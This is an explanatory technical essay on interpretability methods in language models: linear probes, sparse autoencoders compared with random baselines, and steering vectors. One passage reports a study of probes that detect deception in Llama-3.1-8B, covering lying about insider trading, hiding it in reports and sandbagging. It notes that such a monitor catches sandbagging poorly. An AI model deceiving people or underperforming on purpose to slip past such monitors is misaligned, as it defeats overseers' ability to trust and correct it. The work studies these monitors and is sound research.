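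On the cartoon scenes, the raw pixels' reverse R² is nearly as high as the pretrained model's, and their share of the ceiling is higher. The pretrained model's large advantage over random weights on this property may therefore partly reflect how much a random network scrambles its input. The transfer result is better evidence of learned structure in DINOv3, but it does not hold for every model. CLIP, an image model trained with captions, transferred between styles hardly better with its learned weights than with random ones (0.34 against 0.31).

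Reverse R² can also be higher for an untrained network than for a trained one. On dSprites, a set of simple white shapes on a black background, linear probes decoded the shapes' properties better from pretrained DINOv3 than from its random version, with a forward R² of 0.42 against 0.16. But the pretrained network's reverse R² was 0.09, against 0.61 for the random version. The properties of a lone shape account for much of the variation between these images, so a random network that stays close to its input gets a high reverse R². Kutluozen and colleagues therefore describe high scores on their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model of the chosen properties.

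### Low-variance directions can still matter

A network can rely heavily on a direction with little variance, because the next layer can multiply it by large weights. Reverse predictivity, like the angle between two activations, therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates. In the earlier example of two properties among 1,000 unrelated coordinates, multiplying the two property coordinates by 10 and dividing the weights applied to them by 10 raises the reverse R² from 0.02 to 0.67 and leaves the forward R² at 1. Weight decay makes the choice of coordinates less arbitrary, as the simulation showed, but does not fully determine it.

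Superposition makes low scores even less informative for language models. If a model linearly represented a million uncorrelated features with equal variance, each would explain only a millionth of the total variance. Each feature would fail the test even though its representation was exactly linear. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance-based tests underweight sparse and superposed features, as well as properties that lie along a curve.

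Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that variance was also a poor guide to which directions make a probe transfer. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three other kinds of dishonest behaviour. The AUROC was 0.87 for denying insider trading when asked, 0.71 for hiding it in a report, and 0.61 for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Probes trained on the new behaviours reached 0.87 to 0.95 using only the top 100 principal components of the role-play data, so the information was present in all three cases.

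They then searched for the components that made the original probe transfer best. Using 8 to 15 components raised the AUROC by 0.22 on the insider-trading reports and 0.23 on sandbagging. The same number of highest-variance components did much worse on both. The search used labels from the new data, so it shows that a transferable probe exists but doesn't fairly estimate how well one would do in practice. When a language model picked components based on descriptions of their most extreme examples, without seeing the new data, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.88 on the insider-trading reports but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars did not intervene on the components, so the results don't show whether the model itself uses them.

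The transformer's architecture is another reason to expect learned features to be linear. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, note that parts of a transformer, including its last step, can only take dot products with the residual stream. For such a part to read a feature correctly in every context, the relevant information must always lie along the same directions. To test this, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear last step with a non-linear one. The model got about 95 per cent of new problems right, but in some runs a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20 per cent right. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe worked.

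This experiment shows that linear probes can fail on information that a network clearly has. The theoretical argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it assumes that the model reads the feature linearly. It gives a reason why probes should find features that the model reads this way, but it does not imply that the model reads everything a probe can find.

### What a probe result establishes

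If a linear probe is highly accurate on new examples, a single dot product can extract the property from the activations, at least for inputs like those in the test. A neuron in the next layer could extract it too, though perhaps none does. To claim that training made the property readable, a researcher also has to show that the probe is more accurate than the same probe on a randomised network and on the raw input. For text, word counts are a natural way to represent the raw input.

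Some uses of a probe require only that a property can be read from the model's activations. A probe that monitors a model for deception has to work on the conversations it will be used on, but it doesn't have to use the same direction as the model. The drop to an AUROC of 0.61 on sandbagging is therefore a serious problem for such a monitor, while a low reverse R² might not be. Showing that the model relies on the property requires interventions along the probe's direction, because even a perfect probe may detect information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

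## Sparse autoencoders compared with random dictionaries

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is another search for useful directions. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the result against, so researchers score how well an SAE rebuilds activations, how easily its parts can be described in words, and how useful those parts are for probing and editing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether good scores show that an SAE has found the model's own features.

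Each unit of an SAE, called a latent, has an encoder vector that determines when it fires and a decoder vector that it adds to the reconstruction. Most of the disagreement about these tests concerns which of the two vectors a score depends on.

### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues first made artificial activations from known features. For the features, they drew 3,200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions, and they built each activation by adding about 20 of them, with coefficients around 1. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active latents, and measured the cosine between each true feature and the closest decoder vector.

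When all features were equally frequent, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered almost none of them. One of the three, BatchTopK, explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 features had a decoder vector with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest readings on every input, and it recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

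In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on one input in 16 and the rarest on one in 316,000. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features. The other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages weight rare and common features equally. With this range of frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for just over half of all the times any feature is active, and the most common 43 per cent account for nearly 99 per cent. TopK therefore found almost all the features that mattered for reconstruction. It still explained no more variance than the SAEs that had missed most of them, so explained variance is a poor guide to whether an SAE has the right directions.

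### Whether the test was too hard

One objection is that there was too much interference for any SAE to handle. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the √(k/d) rule says that reading a feature with its own vector gives an error with a standard deviation of √(20/100), or about 0.45. On a typical input, about 420 inactive features would have readings above 0.5, and only about seven of the twenty largest readings would belong to active features. In the main experiments on real activations, with 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 0.26.

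Vompa notes that a standard SAE encoder is limited to this kind of reading because it computes one dot product per latent. Vompa's formula for reliable readings, with an error of at most 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, gives about 2,100 dimensions here instead of 100.

The objection explains why the reconstructions were imperfect, but TopK's 99.9 per cent shows that it can't fully explain the missing features. An SAE can learn the right directions even if many individual readings are wrong, probably because the errors average out over many examples. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions.

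Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k, an artificial data set with correlated features. The average best cosine ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 across SAE types, with TopK again the highest. Random vectors would score about 0.13, so every type had learned something about the true directions. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the same data set with its recommended settings and reported average cosines between 0.56 and 0.79. The two studies match features differently, so their figures are not directly comparable, but training details probably affect the scores too. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the performance and stability of SAEs depend heavily on the training recipe.

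*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) offers another sign that training finds part of the answer. A slower dictionary-learning algorithm had an initial matching score of 0.87 out of 1 when it started from a trained TopK decoder, and it reached 0.94 within five rounds. When it started from a random dictionary, its initial score was 0.30 and it needed about fifty rounds.

### SAEs with random parts

Real activations come with no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with three baselines instead. The frozen decoder has random decoder vectors that never change, while the encoder learns as usual. The frozen encoder has random encoder vectors, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn. In the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder vector starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting position must stay at or above 0.8.

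They trained all of these, along with ordinary SAEs, on 500 million tokens of web text. The activations came from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. For Gemma, which has a width of 2,304, each SAE had 73,728 latents.

They used four scores:

- Explained variance measures reconstruction.
- For interpretability, one language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. Guessing scores 0.5.
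- For probing, a classifier has to detect a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from a single latent. Guessing again scores 0.5.
- For editing, the researchers swap latent values between prompts, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone.

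In the main comparisons, a baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for a trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The baselines' latents also seemed meaningful on inspection. One fired on words expressing kindness, and another on phrases about future events and deadlines.

The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version concludes only that current scores are insufficient evidence of meaningful features, and Korznikov and colleagues now describe their findings as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their detailed results support the weaker conclusion. These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 latents active per token:

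| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, matched to the activations' covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, all directions equally likely | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

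The headline figures of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing come from different baselines. The first is from a frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing, and the second is from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing. No baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across both models and two SAE types, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The frozen encoder did badly on interpretability, with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

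The editing score also has a high floor, because an edit that does nothing leaves all the other facts unchanged and so scores about 0.5. One frozen SAE for Llama had collapsed, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, but it still scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained SAE.

### What a random dictionary can rebuild

A random dictionary of this size has no vector close to any particular feature. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and a given feature has a standard deviation of 1/48. The largest of 73,728 such cosines is about 0.09, so the closest vector is about 85 degrees from the feature.

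But the dictionary has 32 times as many vectors as the space has dimensions, and the encoder can choose which ones to use. Suppose it chooses the 160 vectors with the largest dot products with an activation x, after we subtract the mean. Those 160 cosines average 3.1 standard deviations, or 0.066. If we add the vectors together, their components along x add up to

160 × 0.066 ≈ 10.5

Their components at right angles to x are random and largely cancel, leaving a length of about √160 ≈ 12.6. The sum therefore has a squared cosine with x of

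10.5² / (10.5² + 12.6²) ≈ 0.41

The sum, scaled to the right length, explains 41 per cent of x, even though its vectors are unrelated to the model. The same calculation for Llama, with 131,072 latents and a width of 4,096, gives 30 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues measured 40 to 46 per cent for such decoders on Gemma and 27 to 29 per cent on Llama.

The calculation makes no assumptions about x, so a random dictionary would explain about as much of the variance in pure noise. We should therefore expect an explained variance of 0.43 in this setting even without any structure, far below the trained SAE's 0.85. Sampling the decoder vectors from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations raises the baseline only to 0.57, so covariance alone does not account for the difference.

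Probing scores are easier to reach with random vectors. A vector's reading depends only on the directions in which the activations vary, and these may be few. If nearly all the variance were in 50 directions, the best of 73,728 random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.6 with a given target, measured within those directions. The probing test picks the best latent for each concept, so a larger dictionary gives it more chances to find a good match.

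Something similar probably explains why random latents can be interpretable. A typical latent fires on about 0.2 per cent of tokens, those whose activations lie furthest along its encoder vector. Similar texts have similar activations, so the texts furthest along even an arbitrary direction often have something in common.

### A vector can be near its random start and near a feature

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, and Korznikov and colleagues treat it as nearly random. They calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted 37 degrees of any starting vector is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. Therefore, no decoder vector can point exactly at the feature.

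A decoder vector can get much closer to the feature than chance would allow, however. A unit vector w that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random start r can be written as

w = 0.8r + 0.6l

where l is a unit vector at right angles to r that training can choose freely. If l points almost exactly at a feature, w has a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. In 2,304 dimensions this is 29 standard deviations above zero. The good scores of the soft-frozen decoder are therefore compatible with every latent having learned a real feature and carrying a random component as well.

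A follow-up experiment suggests that the learned component matters. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Fixing the vectors lowered explained variance to 0.43 and the editing score to 0.56. Letting each vector turn by up to 18 degrees therefore accounts for most of the difference between the fixed decoder and the soft-frozen one.

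The same point applies to their argument that SAEs learn lazily. They observed that a tenth of the way through training, the SAE already explained 82 per cent of the variance, while its decoder vectors still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting positions. But an SAE can learn a great deal through changes of that size, even though they look small.

### Which scores depend on the decoder

Chanin's audit is the most useful published response to the frozen baselines, although Chanin presents it as complementary work. For one control, Chanin shuffled the decoder vectors of a published Gemma-2-2B SAE among its latents, so that each latent fired on the same inputs as before but added the wrong vector. A second control had random weights throughout, with a threshold set so that the usual number of latents fired.

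| SAE | Probing, five latents | Interpretability | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Random weights | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or interpretability, because both tests use only the latents' activations. An SAE with a frozen decoder and a trained encoder should therefore do well on them, and its success is not evidence that a trained decoder is meaningless. The SAE with random weights scored clearly lower on all six benchmarks that Chanin tried, but it still scored 0.74 on probing, which someone who hadn't run this control could mistake for a weak success.

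Chanin also measured how much scores vary when one repeats a test on the same SAE. For single-latent probing, the scores of two SAEs must differ by about 0.035 for a single run of each to tell them apart. The headline gap of 0.03 is smaller, so one run of the test could not have shown either a difference or a tie.

Even a reliable probing score would not establish that the directions are right. On the artificial data, probes allowed to use 16 latents detected the features an SAE was large enough to learn with over 99 per cent accuracy. This held for nearly every SAE, although average cosines were only 0.56 to 0.79. A latent could also have the right direction and still fail to detect its feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that the usual cosine test of recovery checks only decoder vectors, while the encoder determines whether a latent ever fires.

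Tests of causal effects seem more promising. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on the circuit that a language model uses to identify who receives something in a sentence. Researchers tried to control the model's answer by editing a few latents, and an SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. Two other benchmarks also detect a shuffled decoder, but Chanin found that one gives lower scores the longer an SAE trains, and that the other ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

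### SAEs trained on random transformers

Frozen baselines test whether training the SAE contributed to a score. Because they use a trained language model, they can't show whether training the language model contributed. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this by training ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

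The experiments used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and randomised them in several ways. Some versions kept the trained token embeddings, and others had random embeddings too. In a further control, the trained model received a new random vector in place of a token's embedding each time the token appeared.

In the largest model, interpretability scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and randomised scores differed more in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference. Reconstruction measures were often similar for trained and randomised models too.

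The control suggests where the interpretable latents come from. Like the untrained BERT in the dead-salmon experiment, a random transformer still tells words apart, and any latent that fires on one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues show that random weights can preserve such structure. If an input is a sum of a few feature vectors,

x = Dz + noise

then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

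Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

which is still a sum of a few vectors with the same feature values z. They also found signs that random nonlinear layers make their inputs sparser, and left open which effect is more important in a transformer.

Heap and colleagues did separate trained models from random ones with a simple measure of how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later latents respond to more abstract properties. In random models it stayed low, because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

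An interpretable latent is therefore good evidence of a pattern in the text, but weaker evidence that the model has learned anything. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still capture more from trained transformers than from random ones, but average interpretability scores are too crude to show any such difference.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

If very different dictionaries could describe the same activations equally well, it would make little sense to ask which one contains the model's own features. Peng and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this cannot happen. Suppose that M feature vectors describe every activation, using at most K of them at a time. Their theorem requires three things:

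1. The description is exact, with feature values that are never negative.
2. As in compressed sensing, no combination of up to 2K feature vectors comes close to cancelling out. Any rival dictionary has to meet the same requirement for its own vectors.
3. Every set of K features occurs together on some inputs, with values that vary freely enough that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.

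Another dictionary that also describes every activation exactly can't then do so with fewer than K active vectors. If it has the same M and K, it is the same dictionary with its vectors in a different order. If it has fewer than M vectors, some inputs require at least 2K of them.

Peng and colleagues compare this to choosing a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". They would then need two words to describe a tree alone, "sidewalktree" and another meaning "no sidewalk". The proof links each true vector to the rival vectors needed to rebuild it. If the rival always uses fewer than 2K vectors, each true vector can be paired with a different one of its linked rival vectors, so the rival must contain at least M vectors.

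This makes the idea of a model's own features more precise, but it does not show that any particular SAE has found them. The theorem allows larger dictionaries that use K or more vectors at a time. It also applies only to exact descriptions, and a trained SAE that explains 85 per cent of the variance is far from exact.

A second theorem covers approximate descriptions by dictionaries too small to hold every feature. It guarantees recovery of a feature if its frequency is large enough compared with the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit. The dictionary must also use the right K and have an error within a constant factor of the best possible. The SAEs in the synthetic test didn't meet the error condition. They had room for all 3,200 features, so the best possible error was essentially zero, but they left 29 per cent of the variance unexplained. Their failure is therefore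 compatible with the theorem, since training can fail to find a unique answer even when one exists.

Language also violates the third condition. A text about jazz is always about music, so "jazz" never occurs without "music". Whenever a child feature j implies its parent i, we can choose any positive λ and write

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

The right-hand side has a different vector for the child, but both features are active on the same inputs as before. For such hierarchies, Peng and colleagues prove only that an SAE can recover which inputs each feature is active on. Two SAEs could have features that are active on the same inputs and still have different decoder vectors.

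### Stability as a test

The theory predicts that frequent features will reappear in separately trained SAEs. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of increasing size on two text-embedding models and counted decoder vectors from different SAEs as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70 per cent of the vectors in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents.

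Frozen decoders would fail this test. In the narrower model, which has 3,072 dimensions, a cosine of 0.7 is 39 standard deviations from zero, so independently drawn random decoders would have no matches. Two soft-frozen vectors that had learned exactly the same feature from independent starts would typically have a cosine of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

The starts have to be independent, though, because soft-frozen vectors with the same start would typically have a cosine of at least 0.64 with each other even if they had learned unrelated things. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that one proposed type of SAE appeared stable because of shared initialisation, not because of the method itself.

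SAEs have been less stable in other settings. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025, according to Chanin, that SAEs differing only in their random seed shared about 30 per cent of their features. The difference may arise partly because small dictionaries contain mostly frequent features, which the theory expects to be the most stable. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the residual stream of a language model. They also did not train SAEs on randomised copies of their embedding models, where latents for common words might be just as stable.

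## What adding a steering vector does to an activation

Unlike probes and sparse autoencoders, which only read activations, steering changes them, so it can test whether a direction affects what the model does. But adding any vector, even a random one, lengthens an activation and turns it away from its original direction. A steering result is hard to interpret without knowing how large these side effects are.

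### Length and angle

Suppose we add a random vector to an activation h, and the vector is c times as long as h. In thousands of dimensions the two are almost at right angles, so they form the short sides of a right-angled triangle. The new activation is √(1 + c²) times as long as h and makes an angle of arctan(c) with it.

The attention and MLP modules of a transformer work on a normalised copy of the residual stream, which removes the extra length. After normalisation, every component of h is smaller by a factor of √(1 + c²).

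| Relative size c | Turn | Length compared with before | Original components after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.005 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 1.12 | 89% |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 | 71% |
| 2 | 63° | 2.24 | 45% |
| 4 | 76° | 4.12 | 24% |

The table also holds for a steering vector aimed at a particular feature, provided the vector is roughly orthogonal to h, but it changes that feature much more than a random vector would. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector changes the reading along any fixed direction by about c|h|/64. A vector aimed along that direction changes it by c|h|, or 64 times as much.

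Whether a change of c|h| is large depends on how strong features normally are. If h consists of 50 equally strong, orthogonal features, each has a value of |h|/√50, or 0.14|h|. An aimed vector with c = 0.14 adds as much as switching the feature fully on, but turns the activation by only 8 degrees. A random vector of the same size changes a typical feature's reading by 0.002|h|. Even a random vector with c = 1 changes the most affected of a million features by about 0.08|h|, a little over half the value of an active feature.

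This is why aimed vectors can work at strengths where random vectors have little effect. But both cause the same loss, shown in the last column of the table. At c = 4, every original component shrinks by three quarters, including those that carry information the model uses from the prompt.

### The cost of stronger steering

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that, in the limit of strong steering, a transformer's output doesn't depend on its prompt. Each later module normalises its input, so the vector it adds cannot exceed some fixed size. The steering vector αv grows with the steering strength α, so it eventually becomes much larger than everything else in the residual stream. The final normalisation then leaves only the direction of v, and the output probabilities depend on v alone. The argument also holds for a random v.

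The experiments covered eleven language models and twelve concepts, adding the vector at every token of the prompt. With very strong steering towards joy, the most probable next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The prediction loss on ordinary web text rose with steering strength and then levelled off, as expected once the prompt no longer affects the predictions.

For weak steering, they used a simplified model in which each concept is a set of tokens. Let M(z) be how much more probable token z is, on a logarithmic scale, in texts with the concept than in texts without it. Steering with strength α adds αM(z) to the token's logit, apart from a constant. If the model's predictions were perfect beforehand, its average loss rises by about

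α² × (variance of M) / 2

The increase in loss has no term proportional to α, because perfect predictions already minimise the loss and small changes near a minimum barely raise it. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely, with M = 1 and M = −1. At α = 0.1, the favoured token's probability rises from 50 to 55 per cent and the loss rises by 0.005. Doubling α to 0.2 doubles the gain in probability to 10 percentage points and quadruples the increase in loss to 0.02.

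Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. Their proof assumes perfect predictions, which no real model makes, but the measured loss was also U-shaped around zero steering strength in all their models. They also found that as strength increased, most concept-related tokens became more probable and then less probable, as probability concentrated on a few tokens. The best strength is therefore intermediate, and in their theory it varies with the prompt.

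### Plateaus around real activations

So far we have assumed that a model responds to each change in proportion to its size. Experiments suggest that models respond to small changes much less than this assumption predicts.

In a 2024 *Interim research report* with Mendel, Heimersheim rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping their length constant. The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. By the arithmetic above, that is like adding a random vector with c = 0.84 and then normalising. When the starting point was a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately. Heimersheim called the regions where the output barely changes activation plateaus.

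The proposed explanation is error correction. A network that computes with features in superposition has constant small interference between them. If it ignores readings below some threshold, a random vector will have little effect, because it changes a huge number of readings by a tiny amount each. But the report cautions that there may be simpler explanations, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

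Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word and moved the activation at that word, after the first layer, in a straight line from one prompt's value to the other's. The output of a small Qwen model stayed almost constant, changed abruptly, and then stayed almost constant again as the activation moved from "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same text ending in "in". The output changed at a steady rate between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", which they took to mean that both activations were in the same stable region.

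They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps became sharper with more training and were generally sharper in larger models. In models with random weights, the output changed at a nearly constant rate, so training creates the plateaus. Researchers found the same plateaus and jumps when they steered around the weekday ring at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B.

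The MLPs seem to cause the plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Activation plateaus* that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large became flatter with each layer between the change and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant along the path removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without layer normalisation, so they do not require the shrinking described above, though normalisation may still contribute in models that have it.

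Some pairs of prompts show no plateau, and the effect is weaker for changes at later layers. Janiak and colleagues mention Gemma as an exception, although a later study found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. Heimersheim worked on all these studies, so replication by other groups would be valuable.

### Directions that provoke a stronger response

The interim report also found that moving an activation towards another real activation changed GPT-2's output at a shorter distance than moving it towards a random one. Heimersheim took this as a sign that models are especially sensitive to feature directions, but lost confidence in that interpretation two months later.

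Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that moving an activation x towards y partly deletes x, because it means adding a multiple of y − x. If x and y are orthogonal and equally long, y − x has a cosine of −0.71 with x. Adding such a vector at c = 1 turns the activation by 67.5 degrees, rather than the 45 degrees an orthogonal vector would give, and shortens it by about a quarter.

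They therefore used differences between two activations, neither of which was x. Real activations then had hardly more effect than random vectors with the same mean and covariance. Deletion seems to matter in other experiments too. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, cite Jack Lindsey's finding that removing an active SAE latent harmed a model much more than doubling it did.

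Random vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction had much less effect than covariance-matched ones, probably because later layers rely mainly on directions in which activations vary. If nearly all the variance of the activations is in 50 of 4,096 dimensions, a covariance-matched vector of length c|h| changes the activation's component along each of those 50 by about c|h|/√50. That is about nine times as much as an ordinary random vector of the same length.

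All the SAE decoder vectors that Lee and Heimersheim tested had larger effects than ordinary random vectors, but only some had larger effects than covariance-matched random vectors. Vectors from sparser SAEs had larger effects. Vectors from SAEs trained to preserve the model's output did not have larger effects than those from standard SAEs.

The best evidence for special directions compares directions with mixtures of themselves. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turned early activations until the response in a late layer crossed a threshold. Let t₁ and t₂ be the sizes of push needed along two directions separately, and s₁ and s₂ the parts of a combined push that just reaches the threshold. They fitted the equation

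(s₁/t₁)^p + (s₂/t₂)^p = 1

If p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters, provided each direction is measured in units of its own threshold. If p is larger, a push along a mixture of two directions has to be larger than a push along either one alone to reach the threshold. An exponent of 2 can favour at most d directions over all others, where d is the number of dimensions, so a network that favours more than d features needs a larger exponent.

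The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B. The last column shows the extra push that an even mixture needs, 2^(1/2 − 1/p) − 1, where p is the average exponent.

| Type of direction | Average p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| SAE decoder vectors | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| Directions optimised for a large response | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
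| Difference of means for randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | under 1% |

Five other models gave the same result for concepts, and the exponent fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the concept vectors towards random ones. The model therefore responds differently to concept directions than to random ones, but the difference is small. If each direction had an independent threshold, an even mixture of two would need a 41 per cent larger push.

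Imperfect concept vectors may account for some of the shortfall. In a toy network with known features, the true features gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them gave only 2.3 to 2.6. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider other explanations, including a mechanism that returns activations to the curved surface where they normally lie. In preliminary work, a search for the directions with the highest exponents found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent alone is not enough to identify a feature.

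### Why vectors that look unrelated can steer alike

Most steering vectors are estimates from a limited number of examples. Suppose two classes of activations differ by 4 units along one direction, with noise of variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. The difference between the averages of 100 examples per class contains the true difference, with length 4, and noise of length 9.05, as in the probe example. The two parts are nearly orthogonal, so

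cosine with the true direction = 4 / √(4² + 9.05²) = 0.40

Two estimates from separate samples have only the true difference in common:

cosine between the estimates = 4² / (4² + 9.05²) = 0.16

These estimates have a cosine similarity of 0.16, ten times the chance spread of 1/64, although they are 81 degrees apart and would look unrelated on a diagram. Adding either one moves an activation the full 4 units along the true direction, and the noise in each estimate changes the reading along any other fixed direction by only about 0.14 units. The main drawback is that an activation of length 64 turns by 9 degrees, instead of the 3.6 degrees that the true difference alone would cause.

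The cosine between the two estimates rises to 0.66 with 1,000 examples per class and to 0.95 with 10,000. Estimates of real steering vectors converge with far fewer examples.

Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared steering vectors computed from different numbers of activation pairs in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour. For most sets, the vector from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all 500. The 100 pairs were among the 500, but with pure noise that overlap would give a cosine of only √(100/500), or 0.45.

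Convergence is fast because the individual differences in Braun's data are not much longer than their average. They were only two to a little over four times as long, whereas in the example above, the difference between one activation from each class is about 23 times as long as the true difference. Each of Braun's pairs used the same question with two different answers, so the question's contribution cancelled out. If we treat the rest as random noise, we would expect ratios of two to four to give cosines of 0.95 to 0.99 between the vectors from 100 and 500 pairs.

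Sampling noise is a poor explanation for differences between well-estimated steering vectors. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors computed from seven types of prompt for the same behaviours. Some prompts included an instruction or worked examples, and some ended with the answer already filled in. With a few hundred samples, vectors from the same prompt type had cosines above 0.99. Vectors from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet on average they all steered in the intended direction and about equally well.

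A shared component could explain this. Suppose two steering vectors share a component of length 1 for the behaviour, and each also has a component of length 3 for its own prompt format, with all three components orthogonal. The cosine between the vectors is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, but both move the activation equally far along the behaviour direction.

The shared component is probably only part of the explanation. If it fully explained the vectors' effects, every vector should affect the same test questions. Braun found that the prompt types mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours, but their effects on individual questions were much less closely related, and were negatively correlated for some pairs of prompt types. The vectors therefore probably influence the answer partly in different ways.

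Steering vectors can also differ when the prompts stay the same. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, learned steering vectors for Gemma 3 12B by gradient descent. One task was to predict the outputs of a Python function hidden behind a six-letter codename. Adding the learned vector at the codename also enabled the model to describe the function, which it had not been trained to do. Vectors from different random seeds had low cosine similarity with each other and with the obvious candidate, the average activation for the real function minus the average for the codename. Training only constrains the parts of a vector that affect the loss, so the rest can differ from run to run.

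A low cosine between two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that they affect different behaviours. We have to compare their effects on the model's outputs to find out.

### An accurate average can still steer badly

Steering vectors that work on average often fail on individual inputs. Braun and colleagues found that for about a third of test questions, steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative. The share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour, and no prompt type fixed the problem.

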